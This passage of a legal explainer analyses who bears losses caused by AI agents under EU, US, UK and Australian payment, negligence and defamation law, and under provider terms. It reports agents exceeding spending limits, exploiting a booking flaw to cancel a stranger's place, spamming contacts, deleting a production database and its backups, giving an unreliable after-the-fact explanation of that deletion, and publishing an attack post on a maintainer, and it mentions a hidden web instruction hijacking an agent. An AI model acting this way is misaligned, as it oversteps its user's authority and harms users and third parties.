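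Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including making contracts, without a human having to intervene. Under Article 26, a company that offers such a system to consumers must ask them, on first use, which contracts they want to confirm. They can choose to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set, such as a maximum price, or none, and they can change this choice at any time. When the user has chosen to confirm, the agent must show her the key information before she commits.

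The user with the espresso machine could have told her agent to ask before spending more than €300. If the agent ignored this setting, its provider would probably be in breach of the new digital chapter. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), any breach of that chapter would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice and carry the corresponding remedies. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in the cross-border cases it would handle itself.

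Those duties fall on the company that supplies the agent. They would not by themselves cancel a contract with an innocent shop, so the user would still rely on her right to withdraw. The proposal's recitals state that a consumer who uses an agent keeps all her consumer rights, even if she has turned off all confirmations.

The strictest rule applies when the provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant. The agent must then disclose the conflict and get the user's confirmation, whatever setting she chose. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time it proposed a purchase involving a conflict. The rule would expose the kind of hidden instruction to favour certain shops that worries Christina Lee, the critic of "shadow principals".

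The proposal leaves gaps. Article 26 does not cover financial services, and Article 27 relaxes the information duties when both sides use automated systems, an arrangement that may become the normal way to shop. Article 26 applies to traders, so someone who installs a free program such as OpenClaw may have no trader to hold to these duties, or only the company that sells access to the model. The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force, so they are unlikely to help anyone before 2028.

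### Regulation E and the missing "person"

American law on the payment itself depends on the kind of card. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines a transfer as unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

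A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer furnished the card, code or other means of access (the "access device") to the person who made the transfer. This exception lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Under the official comment, the consumer is "fully liable" if someone with permission to make transfers, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds that permission. If a father gives his son a debit card to buy $300 of groceries and the son spends $1,900, the father is liable for the full $1,900.

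The espresso case looks the same, except that Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. So the comment about the co-worker, read literally, doesn't apply to an agent.

That seems to help the user, but the definition of an unauthorised transfer also uses the word "person". If the agent is not a person, no "person other than the consumer" made the payment. On this reading, the user paid the shop herself, using software, and her bank owes her no refund.

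Her lawyer could argue that the agent's provider, such as OpenAI or Meta, initiated the payment, since an organisation counts as a person. But she would again be fully liable, because she gave the provider access to her card, which puts the company in the same position as the co-worker.

A user who asked an agent only to compare prices could still argue that she never gave anyone authority to pay, because the official comment describes a consumer who both hands over the card and grants authority to make transfers. The argument has some merit, but the exclusion in the regulation itself refers only to handing over the card. She would also have to return the machine, because a user who keeps it has received a benefit.

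*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, treats the question as largely settled. It puts the loss on the customer who shared her payment credentials, whether with a person or with software, unless she has told the bank that she has withdrawn permission or the bank has broken its own security procedures. It cites no court decision about an AI agent. Still, each reading of the wording leads to roughly the result it describes, and the gap in the definition helps users less than it first appears to.

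A user who disconnects an agent in the provider's app may not have given her bank the notice that the exception requires. If the agent or its provider still has her card details, she should tell the bank as well.

Sole traders have less protection because Regulation E covers only accounts set up primarily for personal, family or household purposes. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. Goodwin explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and that a payment the bank accepts in good faith under that procedure generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

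### The $1,900 payment by debit card, credit card and theft

Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a credit card charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a company that had let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights only. The pilot charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The company had to pay because it had given him apparent authority by handing over the card. A bank would make the same argument about an AI agent that overspends.

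The credit card user can also dispute a charge for goods she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. She must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and she can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. Goodwin thinks this makes it easier for consumers to back out of an agent's purchase, with the shop usually bearing the loss, and warns merchants about "buyer's remorse dressed up" as a billing dispute. But a dispute may not help an honest user. State law decides whether she accepted the goods, and buyers can generally reject only goods that differ from the order, whereas here the shop sent the machine the agent ordered.

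The user's position is very different if a thief caused the purchase, for instance by hiding an instruction on a web page that made the agent send a machine to the thief's address. The table shows what the user would lose if the bank accepts that the payment was unauthorised and treats the hijacking as theft of the means of access. The last two rows apply only if the bank can also show that a prompt report would have prevented the later theft.

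| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overspent by mistake | $1,900 | $1,900, unless she wins a dispute over goods she did not accept |
| A thief took $1,900, and she told the bank within two business days of finding out | $50 | $50 at most, often nothing |
| The same theft, but she waited ten business days and the thief took nothing more | $50 | $50 at most, often nothing |
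| She waited ten business days, and the thief took another $1,000 on the fifth | $500 | $50 at most, often nothing |
| She reported nothing, and the thief took another $1,000 on the 70th day after the bank sent a statement showing the first theft | $1,050 | $50 at most, often nothing |

Under Regulation E, a debit card user's liability depends on how soon they report the loss or theft of a card or code. Someone who reports within two business days of learning about it pays at most $50. Someone who reports later pays the first $50 plus whatever the thief takes after those two days, up to $500 in total. A user who reports on the tenth day therefore still pays at most $50 if the thief took money only in the first two days, but up to $500 if the thief took more after that. The $500 cap does not cover thefts that happen more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first one.

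If the thief never obtained the card or its number, the user can argue that the first two stages don't apply. She would then lose nothing as long as she reported within the 60 days.

Credit card liability is simpler, with a limit of $50 no matter how late the user reports the charge. Under the official comments to Regulation Z, the limit falls to zero when someone orders by phone or online using only the card number and other details printed on the card, because the issuer has no way to identify who is placing the order.

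The bank may well argue that a hijacked agent's payment was authorised, because the thief never touched the account and the user's own agent made the payment with access she had given it. Banks often succeed with a similar argument when a fraudster persuades a customer to send money personally. The user has a better answer here, because the thief is a person other than the consumer, had no authority, and never received the card from her. Regulation E's comments also protect a consumer whose card or code a thief obtained through fraud. Federal law requires the bank to prove that she authorised the transfer, though the bank can try to do so with a record showing that the agent used her credentials in the usual way.

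### British, European and Australian payment rules

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Neither law has an equivalent of the American comment about the co-worker who overspends. The bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove it.

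This wording is better for the user, but British practice is less favourable. In complaints about relatives who had a customer's card and PIN, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has often treated the payments as authorised because the customer had given the relative apparent authority. A bank could take the same view of payments made by an agent. If the bank accepts that a payment was unauthorised, it must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day. The customer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

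Customers can lose up to £35 in the UK and €50 in the EU when someone steals or misuses a card, or the full amount taken if they were grossly negligent with their security details. Giving a password to an unknown agent might qualify as gross negligence. But for most online purchases, UK customers bear none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. A UK user whose hijacked agent bought the espresso machine for a thief would probably pay nothing.

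Another rule is more relevant when an agent overspends by mistake. Both laws allow a refund of an authorised card payment if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The payer has eight weeks to ask for the refund. Legislators had in mind hotels and car-hire firms that take a card number and add charges later.

This rule fits the case of a user who told her agent to spend up to £300 well, provided that her instruction counts as the authorisation. The bank would argue that the authorisation was the agent's final order, which specified exactly £1,900. The rule doesn't specify which one counts. If courts treated the instruction as the authorisation, British and European users would have a protection against overspending that Americans lack.

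EU law also makes the problem less common. For most online card payments, the bank must check the customer's identity with at least two factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and must tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. The user would see €1,900 on her phone before any money moved. Exceptions exist for small payments, trusted payees and charges that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement. If the law required this check and the bank skipped it, a customer who has not acted fraudulently bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment. If she did approve €1,900 with her fingerprint, she has very little basis for disputing the payment.

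In Australia most banks follow the ePayments Code, a voluntary code that binds those that sign up. It protects customers against unauthorised payments, but not against a payment that someone makes with the customer's knowledge and consent. The code does not settle whether a customer who consented to a $300 purchase also consented to a $1,900 one.

### What the banks and card networks want

Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published joint principles for purchases by AI agents in September 2026 (Pizzolato, 2026, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*). The group also includes the Dutch bank ING. The banks warned about safety risks (PYMNTS, 2026, *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side*). They also want each purchase to have a record that others can audit, showing what the customer asked for, what authority she gave, and what happened before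 and after the payment (PYMNTS, 2026, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*).

Banks warn that a customer who authorised an AI to make purchases may be responsible for the charges even if it misunderstood her instructions, according to *Your AI can shop for you*, an October 2026 report by the Utah broadcaster KSL. The report also cites a Visa survey in which only 23% of US consumers said they trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

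By mid-October, four of the biggest US banks let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). This protects customers from an agent that empties a savings account by bank transfer. It does little about unwanted card purchases like the espresso machine, because an agent can pay a shop by card without logging in to the bank.

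Visa and Mastercard are building systems to let agents pay. In August they formed a group with Rain, a stablecoin technology company, and about two dozen others to standardise how agents obtain authorisation (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). In September both released products for managing the risks of AI agents, and they are working with Ant International on a shared method for identifying agents (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*).

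Visa's rules already require agent platforms to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction, according to Goodwin's mid-2026 description. KSL reports that by October Visa was also building payment systems for agents with spending limits and approval controls. A platform that let an agent spend $1,900 on a $300 instruction would probably have to explain to Visa why it had not enforced the user's limit.

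The user can't enforce those rules, because they are part of the contracts between Visa and the companies on its network. A platform that follows the rules avoids Visa's fines, but a customer can still claim that it exceeded her instructions. In such a claim, proof that a platform broke the rules could be useful evidence.

### What a signed payment record can prove

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as a common format for the records the banks want. These records are cryptographically signed digital documents called "mandates". When the user is away, an intent mandate records what she wants and her limits, such as a maximum price. When she is present, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and total. A payment mandate shows the bank and card network that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.

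A signature of this kind shows that a particular key was used to sign a particular document and that nobody has changed the document since. A signed cart mandate for the $1,900 machine gives the user's bank excellent evidence that she authorised the payment. If she signed only an intent mandate with a $300 limit, she can use it as excellent evidence that the agent exceeded her instructions.

That evidence helps the user much more against the shop than against the bank. A shop that received the $300 limit along with a $1,900 order knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. The user could then rely on the law of mistake, or on a rule like UNCITRAL's, which would not otherwise help her. If she paid by debit card, however, the same document might not help her under Regulation E. It proves that she gave the agent access and that the agent exceeded its authority, and those facts make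 the consumer fully liable in the official comment's example of the co-worker.

The signature also can't show who was holding the phone, or whether the user read the document before she approved it. An agent may turn her spoken request into written terms that she never used. A purchase can also satisfy every recorded limit and still be useless. Goodwin gives the example of an itinerary that meets all the user's criteria but leaves her one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could say that a usable ticket was an implied condition, but no mandate would contain it.

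### The argument over who should bear the loss

The bankers' best argument is that a bank can't see what the customer told her agent. It receives a payment request with valid credentials, and it has no part in choosing the software. If it had to refund every purchase that a customer later called a misunderstanding, some customers would invent misunderstandings, and shops would pay for many of the refunds.

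Consumer advocates start from what an individual can control. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, has long wanted Congress to extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that a fraudster tricks a consumer into making. An obvious next step would be to cover payments made by a consumer's AI agent when a fraudster tricks the agent. Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for consumers, works with Stanford University on Loyal Agents, a project whose aim is AI agents that put the user's interests first.

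The advocates have the stronger case on the official comment to Regulation E. Its rule makes sense for a relative or co-worker, because the consumer knows that person and can judge whether to trust them with a card. She can't judge an AI agent the same way or examine how it works. But this is a better reason to make the provider pay than to make the bank pay. The provider could have programmed a firm $300 limit, while the bank didn't know about any limit.

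Until the law changes, the user can set a spending limit that doesn't depend on the agent following her instructions. If she gives the agent a prepaid card holding $300, or a virtual card with a $300 limit, the bank should decline the $1,900 payment.

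## Reasonable care: harm the agent does to other people

A card with a $300 limit protects the user's own money, but it doesn't protect other people from harm her agent does. If the agent deletes a neighbour's business records while tidying an online folder he shares with her, and he spends $2,000 having them rebuilt, he would sue for negligence because he has no contract with her. He would have to prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she did not take reasonable care, and that her carelessness caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

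Nobody appears to have brought such a claim against a private user yet, although a small one could have gone unnoticed because small-claims courts rarely publish their decisions. Few cases about AI harm of any kind have reached the courts, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A judge would have to reason from older cases, such as those about drifting barges and severed power cables.

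In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed group of lawyers, published its view of how English judges should do this. The statement does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). The taskforce concluded that ordinary negligence law applies to AI. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. Because software is not a person, the user is not vicariously liable for it, and the neighbour would have to show that the user herself was careless.

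### Duty and foreseeability

In the United States, people generally owe reasonable care to anyone whose body or property their conduct might physically harm. Using an AI agent neither creates a separate duty nor raises the standard of care, as Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025). For example, if a user must take reasonable care with her neighbour's files when she tidies a folder by hand, she must also do so when she delegates the job to an agent.

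Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so she would gain little by arguing that nobody could have predicted which files the agent would delete. Anyone who lets software delete files can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones. Herbosch uses this rule to answer scholars who think AI is too unpredictable for negligence law.

His answer assumes that current systems perform specific tasks and therefore cause easily identified kinds of harm. He accepts that this may change as agents become more autonomous. The Melbourne gym case already barely fits that assumption. In April 2026, few gym members would have expected an agent making a booking to exploit a software flaw and cancel a stranger's place. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the case to warn that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve a goal but conflict with what the user wanted. A user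 who sends an agent on a similar errand now would find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

### When the only loss is money

Someone who loses a booking loses something of value without suffering injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. In common-law countries, a careless person usually does not have to pay for it. Herbosch cites the American Law Institute's position that there is no general duty to avoid causing such loss.

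In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), for example, contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steelworks. The steel company recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 profit on four more batches it could not melt, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. One cut cable can stop work at hundreds of businesses, and judges did not want a moment's carelessness to create unlimited liability.

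The person who lost first place on the gym waitlist would face the same obstacle. So would a traveller who had to pay for another hotel room because a stranger's agent cancelled their reservation.

Australian courts allow more exceptions. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm, and nearby growers lost access to an important market for years although their own crops were healthy. The High Court let the growers recover, partly because the company knew of the risk to them and they couldn't protect themselves. A gym-goer can't protect her place from someone else's agent either, and Andrew Bird, the user, knew that three people were ahead of him. But a court might hesitate to extend a rule about growers' livelihoods to a missed gym class.

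The rules also differ within the EU. French law compensates financial loss on much the same terms as other harm. The main negligence provision in Germany's Civil Code protects listed interests such as health and property, but the list does not include wealth as such.

The neighbour's $2,000 loss is harder to classify. If deleting files damages property, he can claim the cost of restoring them. Some German courts have treated deleting data as damage to the disk that held it. But in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a database is not a physical thing that anyone can possess. The user could rely on that decision to argue that the neighbour's loss is purely financial. She could also argue that he didn't own the disk, because the folder was on a cloud company's server.

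### The cost of a precaution

If the neighbour overcomes that argument, he must show that the user took less care than a reasonable person would have. Inexperience is a poor excuse, since the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971). Expertise can count against a defendant, and Herbosch argues that users should have to take more care the better they understand an agent's limits.

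American lawyers often analyse reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and it sank. The judge, Learned Hand, compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Under the Hand test, an owner is careless if B is less than P × L. If a precaution prevents only some accidents, B is compared with only the part of the expected loss that the precaution prevents.

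In this invented example, a user spends a minute, worth $0.50, checking an action before the agent takes it. One action in 1,000 goes wrong and causes a $2,000 loss, so the expected loss is $2.00 per action. The check catches half the errors, which prevents $1.00 of expected loss. That is twice what the check costs, so skipping it looks careless.

| Invented case | Cost of the check | Expected loss prevented | Does skipping it look careless? |
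|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $0.50 | $1.00 | Yes |
| An error costs $200 | $0.50 | $0.10 | No |
| An error costs $20,000 | $0.50 | $10.00 | Yes |
| The check catches only one error in ten | $0.50 | $0.20 | No |

The last row matters for anyone who approves dozens of requests a day. People who see constant warnings begin to miss the important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. For this reason, Herbosch would slightly relax the standard of care for people who supervise routine, repetitive tasks.

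A setting the user changes once may be a much better precaution than a check she has to repeat. She might need five minutes, or $2.50 of her time, to make the agent move unwanted files to a recycling bin instead of erasing them. With the original numbers, the expected loss over 100 actions is $200. Preventing even a tenth of that would save $20.

Nobody has reliable error rates for household errands, and judges seldom do this arithmetic, but they do weigh the same considerations. Victoria's Wrongs Act, which applies in Melbourne, requires courts to consider the probability and seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the social value of the activity.

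### What a careful user would do

Reasonable care begins with the choice of agent. Herbosch thinks that choosing one clearly unsuitable for the task will generally be negligent. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that OpenClaw was meant for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks, according to The Star. A beginner who connected it to a folder of other people's records would have trouble defending that choice as reasonable.

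A careful user would then give the agent access only to what the task requires. For the shared folder, she could let it work only on her own subfolder, or make a copy of everything first. As with spending, limiting access protects better than an instruction does, but her instructions should still say what the agent must leave alone. "Sort my receipts by month and don't delete anything" is safer than "tidy the folder", which the agent could interpret as permission to delete files.

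She should also personally approve steps that are hard to undo or that affect other people, leave the rest to the agent, and stop it when something goes wrong. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UKJT's examples of carelessness by users who themselves suffer harm include ignoring an AI system's warnings and failing to step in when errors first appear. A judge is unlikely to be more forgiving when the same conduct harms someone else.

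### Official advice as evidence

On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It also recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what an agent does, particularly when other users or outside services may be involved.

The neighbour's lawyer could use this page in an Australian court to help show that the risk was publicly known, and to identify precautions that a government agency considered practical for ordinary people. The user can't defend herself by saying she never read it, because the standard is what a reasonable person in her position would have done.

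But the advice does not set that standard. The Road Traffic Act 1988 allows either side in a civil case to rely on a breach of Britain's Highway Code, but no equivalent statute covers the Directorate's page. The Directorate is also a cybersecurity agency, and its job is to reduce risk, not to decide how much inconvenience is reasonable. Read literally, its advice would rule out connecting an agent to a personal inbox, which is one of the main uses OpenAI and Meta sell their agents for. A judge could reasonably treat the page as cautious advice that many sensible people don't follow in full.

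Mishcon de Reya expects guidance from professional bodies, such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, to influence how courts judge their members' use of AI. Surveyors have to know their profession's rules, but most people who use an agent have never heard of the Directorate. For them, a provider's own warning may be stronger evidence, especially if they had to click past it. A court would also judge Bird by what people knew in April, when his agent removed the other gym-goer.

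### Negligent entrustment

The neighbour might also argue that the user entrusted her account to something she knew was unfit to use it. The American rule on negligent entrustment fits this argument badly. It covers someone who supplies a thing to another person likely to misuse it and cause physical harm, such as someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver. An AI agent is not a person, a login is hardly the kind of thing the rule covers, and the harm is usually financial.

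A plaintiff would lose little by dropping the negligent entrustment argument, because what the user knew about the agent already counts in an ordinary negligence claim. If the agent had deleted the wrong files in March and the user gave it the same access in April, the plaintiff could use that to show carelessness. Entrustment would make more sense against a parent who lets a 12-year-old run an agent connected to the parent's accounts, since the child is a person who may be unfit to run it. Even then, the requirement of physical harm would exclude many claims.

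### Proving that carelessness caused the loss

The neighbour must also show that a reasonable precaution would more likely than not have saved his records. He can lose on this point even if the user was plainly careless. In the invented example, the check catches half the errors, so skipping it fails the Hand test. But if the skipped check is his only evidence, he still loses, because an even chance is not "more likely than not". He needs evidence that the user would have caught this particular error. For example, if an approval screen listed 412 files for deletion, with his company's name in the titles, the error would have been hard to miss.

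Some American courts compensate people for losing a chance of a better outcome, mainly in medical cases. Herbosch would like to extend that approach to AI and expects victims outside medicine to struggle without it. English law has a different exception for harm to which several careless parties each contributed. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT sees no reason in principle why this exception could not apply to AI. That could help the neighbour if both the user and the provider had been careless.

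If the claimant kept no backup of his own, the user can argue that the claimant was partly to blame. In England, Australia and most American states, this would reduce the claimant's damages. In a few states, including North Carolina, it could defeat the whole claim.

Scholars disagree about how much agents add to these difficulties. Herbosch compares the problem to medical negligence, where doctors and courts often can't be sure whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sees a more serious difficulty because an agent may take many steps after a single instruction, and neither the user nor the developer can predict which ones. American law limits liability to harm that was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. Yao accepts that a court can treat errors in general as foreseeable but doubts that it could divide the blame on that basis.

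Yao still thinks existing law is adequate if judges have the agent's log. They would look for the step that caused the harm and ask whether it served the user's goal, whether it was within the permissions she gave, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without her confirmation. In the shared folder example, the log might show that she asked for a tidy folder, the agent decided to remove "duplicates", and it erased the neighbour's files without asking.

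Yao and Herbosch disagree more sharply about who should pay once the facts are clear from the log. Yao compares an agent that chooses its own methods to an independent contractor, so the user would usually not be liable for a harmful method that she neither controlled nor knowingly approved. If the agent abandoned her goal altogether, Yao would end her liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. Herbosch would still ask whether the user was negligent in choosing and supervising the agent.

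Herbosch's view is closer to current law. If users in England are not vicariously liable for software, they have no such liability that could end when an agent abandons its task, and they remain liable for their own carelessness. In California, a user who argued that the agent had acted on its own would come close to the defence that the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prohibits. But Yao is right that records are important. According to the Law Gazette, the UKJT warned that "liability gaps" may emerge because causation is hard to prove when autonomous systems make decisions.

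Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if the records are missing or incomplete. That would usually be the provider for a product such as Muse, but it could be the user for OpenClaw running on a home computer. The user should keep the log once the neighbour complains, even if it hurts her case, because judges can already assume that evidence a party destroyed was unfavourable to that party.

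### More than 500 unwanted messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, installed OpenClaw in January 2026 to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, The Star reports.

A contact who sued Boyd could fairly argue that he was careless. He connected an experimental program to an address book, and he had the training to understand the risk. Sending unwanted messages is also an obvious way for a messaging agent to go wrong.

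The claim would probably fail because the contact suffered only annoyance, which negligence law does not compensate. English and Australian courts generally require a recognised psychiatric illness before they award damages for mental harm alone, and American courts also restrict such claims. If the agent had told a client that Boyd's neighbour was closing her business, the neighbour might have lost money, but that would be economic loss.

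An American recipient might sue instead under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which allows $500 for each unlawful automated call or text. At that rate, 500 messages would cost $250,000. But the Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that the Act's definition of an autodialler covers only equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, which excludes an agent working through its owner's contacts.

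Boyd later changed OpenClaw's code to reduce the risks, which was a sensible response to a warning. If he had reconnected the program unchanged and it had then done something more harmful, he would have found it much harder to defend himself.

### The PocketOS deletion

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database had only a routine task in a test environment. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the founder, Jer Crane, then spent hours helping car-rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS is a company, but a sole trader who runs a booking website could make the same mistakes.

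The rental firms' claims would depend mainly on their contracts with PocketOS. A traveller who arrived to find no car waiting would have no contract with PocketOS and would need to sue it for negligence. A negligence claim for extra taxi fares would most likely fail even if PocketOS had been careless, because the fares would be pure economic loss.

There is good evidence that PocketOS did not take reasonable care. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the company let the agent work with access to live systems instead of confining it to a test environment. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company had not realised how much access the credential gave. Checking would have taken little effort compared with the possible loss.

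Crane put more of the blame on Railway, which hosted the data. Railway's system deleted the data without requiring confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the originals. Those choices made the loss much worse, but they would not necessarily excuse PocketOS, because more than one careless party can cause the same harm. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy elsewhere, but its only separate backup was three months old.

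The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered, which would limit any damages to the cost of the outage and the emergency work. It also advises caution about the details because some came from the agent itself, which wrote a long confession when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. A court should not rely on the confession as proof of what caused the deletion, since a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The command log would be much better evidence.

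### A defamatory post

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he rejected the code because he had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*.

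The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog) reproduces the operator's account. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently and usually answered its questions about comments with instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted autonomously, 20% that the operator had directed it, and 5% that a human had pretended to be an AI.

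Defamation has its own rules, which don't bar claims for financial loss. The claimant must generally show that the defendant published a damaging statement about them to other people. The law usually protects opinions, and a complaint about gatekeeping looks like one. Shambaugh would have a stronger claim over the factual errors he says the post contained, if they damaged his reputation.

An English court would also have to decide whether the operator published the post. The UKJT suggests that a publisher is someone who "participated in, or authorised" publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, the UKJT thinks a person is more likely to be a publisher if they review the output first or deliberately use the AI to publish statements in the course of business. Reviewing an agent's post could therefore increase a user's exposure to a defamation claim, even though failing to review the agent's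 actions is evidence of carelessness in a negligence claim. Reading the post is still worthwhile, because the user can then delete anything defamatory before anyone sees it. Even if she doesn't read it, telling the agent to blog frequently might count as authorising publication.

Australian law is harsher on this point. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), the High Court held that media companies had published other people's comments on their Facebook pages by encouraging and facilitating them, even though the companies did not know what the comments said. Someone who sets up a blog for an agent and tells it to write has arguably done more than those companies did. In *When AI Speaks for Itself*, the law firm Bennett Jones suggests that a Canadian court might hold an individual liable for giving an agent a particular role or for failing to add safeguards.

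In the US, the result could depend on whether Shambaugh is a public figure. A private person must usually prove that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true, and letting an agent publish attacks on named people without reading them could well be negligent. A public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. An operator who never read the post did not know what it said, so as a public figure Shambaugh would have to argue that failing to supervise the agent was reckless.

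American courts have rarely had the chance to decide these questions. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) counted about half a dozen US libel claims over AI output in two years, including Wolf River Electric's claim against Google. Most of the reported cases had settled or were still pending, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Someone in Shambaugh's position would also have to find out whom to sue. Shambaugh had only a few clues about the operator's identity, so he would probably need a court order requiring GitHub or another service to disclose its account records.

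## Recourse: passing the loss to the company behind the agent

A user who paid her neighbour $2,000 for deleted records, or is stuck with a $1,900 espresso machine, may want to recover the money from the company behind the agent. Lawyers call this recourse. Apart from any card refund, she can claim under her contract with the company or argue that the agent was a defective product. The contract is the natural place to start because she accepted its terms when she opened her account.

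### The terms the user accepted

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users "responsible for actions [Dots] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must set clear instructions and limits, review what the Dot does, and monitor their accounts. A user who finds a payment error must promptly raise it with her bank or payment provider, which may reply that she authorised the payment.

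Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", which include operating software and interacting with other systems. The user also acknowledges that these actions may contain errors or not work as she intended.

Circle, the company behind the digital dollar token USDC, offers a wallet that AI agents can pay from. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) go further than OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms in holding the user responsible. They make the user solely responsible for an agent's actions, "even without your specific instructions", and for the actions of any agents it creates. The user also bears the loss if a hidden instruction hijacks the agent, and Circle does not guarantee that its spending limits will work. Meta has adopted similar wording for Moltbook, its social network for AI agents, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make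 Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

Loyal Agents, a project that Consumer Reports runs with Stanford, surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products and found that paid plans did not materially change who bears the risk.

Most of these terms also cap what the user can recover. The table compares these caps for someone who has paid $20 a month for a year.

| Terms | Cap on damages | The most this user could recover | Must a private user indemnify the company? |
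|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | No |
| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | Yes |
| Circle | $250 | $250 | Yes |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). A cap only limits how much the user can recover. She must first prove that the company owes her something, which is difficult when the company supplies the service "as is" and the contract makes her responsible for the agent's actions.

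An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, could cost the user far more than a low cap. The neighbour never accepted Anthropic's terms, so the cap does not apply to him, and he could sue Anthropic for the full $2,000. Anthropic could then ask the user to pay that sum plus its legal fees, which might be many times larger. She would have an argument against paying if Anthropic had itself been careless, because American courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly requires it, and Anthropic's clause does not mention the company's own negligence.

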